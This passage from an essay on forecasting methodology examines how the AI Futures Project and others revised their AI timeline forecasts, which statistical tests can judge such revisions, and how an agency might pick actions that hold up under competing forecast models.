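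Economic forecasters seem to revise too little, and geopolitical forecasters too much. The strength of the news may partly explain the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An AI forecaster with the same habits would revise too much after each new benchmark score and too little after a major surprise.

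### What five revisions can show

The AI Futures Project's record is too short for a useful correlation test. Lifland moved his forecasts later in July and November 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Three of the four revisions after the first went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were random, three or more would match 31% of the time. Even five moves in the same direction would have had a 1 in 16 chance, which is too high to be significant at the usual 5% level.

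FutureSearch, a forecasting group that contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, describes the scenario's forecasters as drifting towards FutureSearch's more conservative position during 2025 and snapping back in early 2026. The dates fit this account, but they can't show whether the forecasters absorbed the same news slowly or learned something different each time. Lifland gave different reasons in July and November, which supports the second explanation.

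The group changed what it was forecasting, which makes the series harder to test. From August 2026 its dates assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. The earlier documentation had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had been leaving it out. Tests of this kind also assume that people keep forecasting in the same way, which a forecaster who replaces the model does not do. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* identifies this assumption in a popular test that compares economists' forecast errors with their revisions.

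How far a forecast date moves means little without the range around it. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can come from correct updating if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. If the spread is known, the expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, equals the expected fall in variance. Lifland's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved by 2, 2 and 1.5 years between April 2025 and April 2026, and the squares of these changes sum to 10.25. If his mean moved in the same way and his standard deviation was ten years, the movement was about a tenth of his initial variance of 100. With a standard deviation of two years, the variance would have been only 4, and this much movement would suggest that the range was too narrow.

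Probabilities allow a clearer test, but it still needs a lot of data. Suppose someone's chance of a milestone before 2028 went from 50% to 20% and back to 50%. The movement is 0.18, with no fall in uncertainty. This is a warning sign, because a forecast that starts at 50% should move by only 0.25 on average before the question is settled. But Augenblick and Rabin can prove a series irrational at the 5% level only if its movement exceeds about 2.07, which would take twelve such round trips. They suspect the true limit is nearer 1.31, or eight round trips.

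A forecast range that widens after new data isn't proof of a mistake. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the AI Futures Project more certain about AC, the reply was that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could easily go up. Uncertainty is most likely to rise if progress is slow, because late dates are spread over more years.

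### Publishing a revision

To make these tests easier in future, modellers should keep every old version in working order, with its data, and publish side-by-side runs whenever they change the structure. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced the December model, gave the change from the old forecast and part of the reason for it in its opening paragraph. Users of the group's website can still choose time horizons instead of coding uplift, but this doesn't restore the April 2026 model because the August release also changed the simulation of training runs.

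Old forecasts should stay online unedited so that readers can compare the original predictions with events. In October 2025, FutureSearch added a note to its *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) saying that it was preserving the article as originally published.

Modellers should also fix their parameters before they see the resulting date. In August 2026 Kokotajlo guessed the parameters for all three of his methods and calculated the dates only afterwards, which makes the agreement between the methods more convincing. The group said that all its forecasters had tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Disclosing this helps readers, but it would be stricter to have someone else run the model, and only after the parameters are final.

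The hardest habit to keep is naming in advance the observations that would force a change. A reader of the December 2025 model asked whether anyone could test it before AC arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted smaller milestones with each forecaster's name attached. *AI 2027* had contained many such predictions, and when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them in February 2026, the result depended on the scoring method. Averaging by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Forecasters therefore also need to choose the scoring rule in advance.

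A useful commitment states the observation, the deadline and the part of the model it would change. These invented examples show the level of detail:

- If two outside assessments before July put the AI-driven acceleration at an AI company above 1.5, the modellers will re-examine the equations that link AI labour to research progress.
- If time horizons on companies' real tasks, such as those Naam collected, grow less than half as fast as benchmark horizons for a year, the modellers will stop using benchmark horizons as the main input.
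- If four of the next ten independent forecasts fall outside their 90% intervals, the modellers will publish a rival structure within three months.

### Choosing actions that work under several structures

People who use these forecasts often have to act before anyone knows which structure is right. titotal, in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, advised them to prefer plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast was mistaken. One way to do this is to compare possible actions under several models.

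For example, suppose a government agency has to be ready to inspect AI companies by the time coding is fully automated. The old structure from the Bayesian example puts this event several years away, and the rival puts it within two years. The invented figures below are losses in millions of dollars, including the harm from being unprepared:

| Action | Loss if the rival is right (early) | Loss if the old structure is right (late) |
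|---|---|---|
| Build the full inspectorate now | 20 | 50 |
| Train a small team that can expand quickly | 35 | 15 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

The agency can multiply each loss by the weight of its structure and add the results:

| Weight of the rival | Full inspectorate | Small team | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41 | 21 | 30 |
| 49% | 35 | 25 | 49 |
| 76% | 27 | 30 | 76 |

The small team has the lowest expected loss whenever the rival's weight is between about 19% and 70%, so the agency doesn't need to settle whether the weight is 30% or 49%. At 76%, the full inspectorate is better, but only by 3 million. Waiting is a poor choice at all three weights, though it would be best if the old structure were certainly right.

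An agency that doesn't trust the weights at all can compare each action with the best one under each structure. The small team is never more than 15 million worse than the best action, while the full inspectorate can be 50 million worse and waiting 80 million.

A compromise such as a small team isn't robust if the team couldn't expand in time, because it would cost money under the old structure and still fail under the rival one. The agency should compare the time needed to expand with the early end of several forecasts, not with their medians. In August 2026, for example, Lifland and colleagues each gave AC at least a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. An agency that needed a year to expand would already have been too late to prepare for that case.
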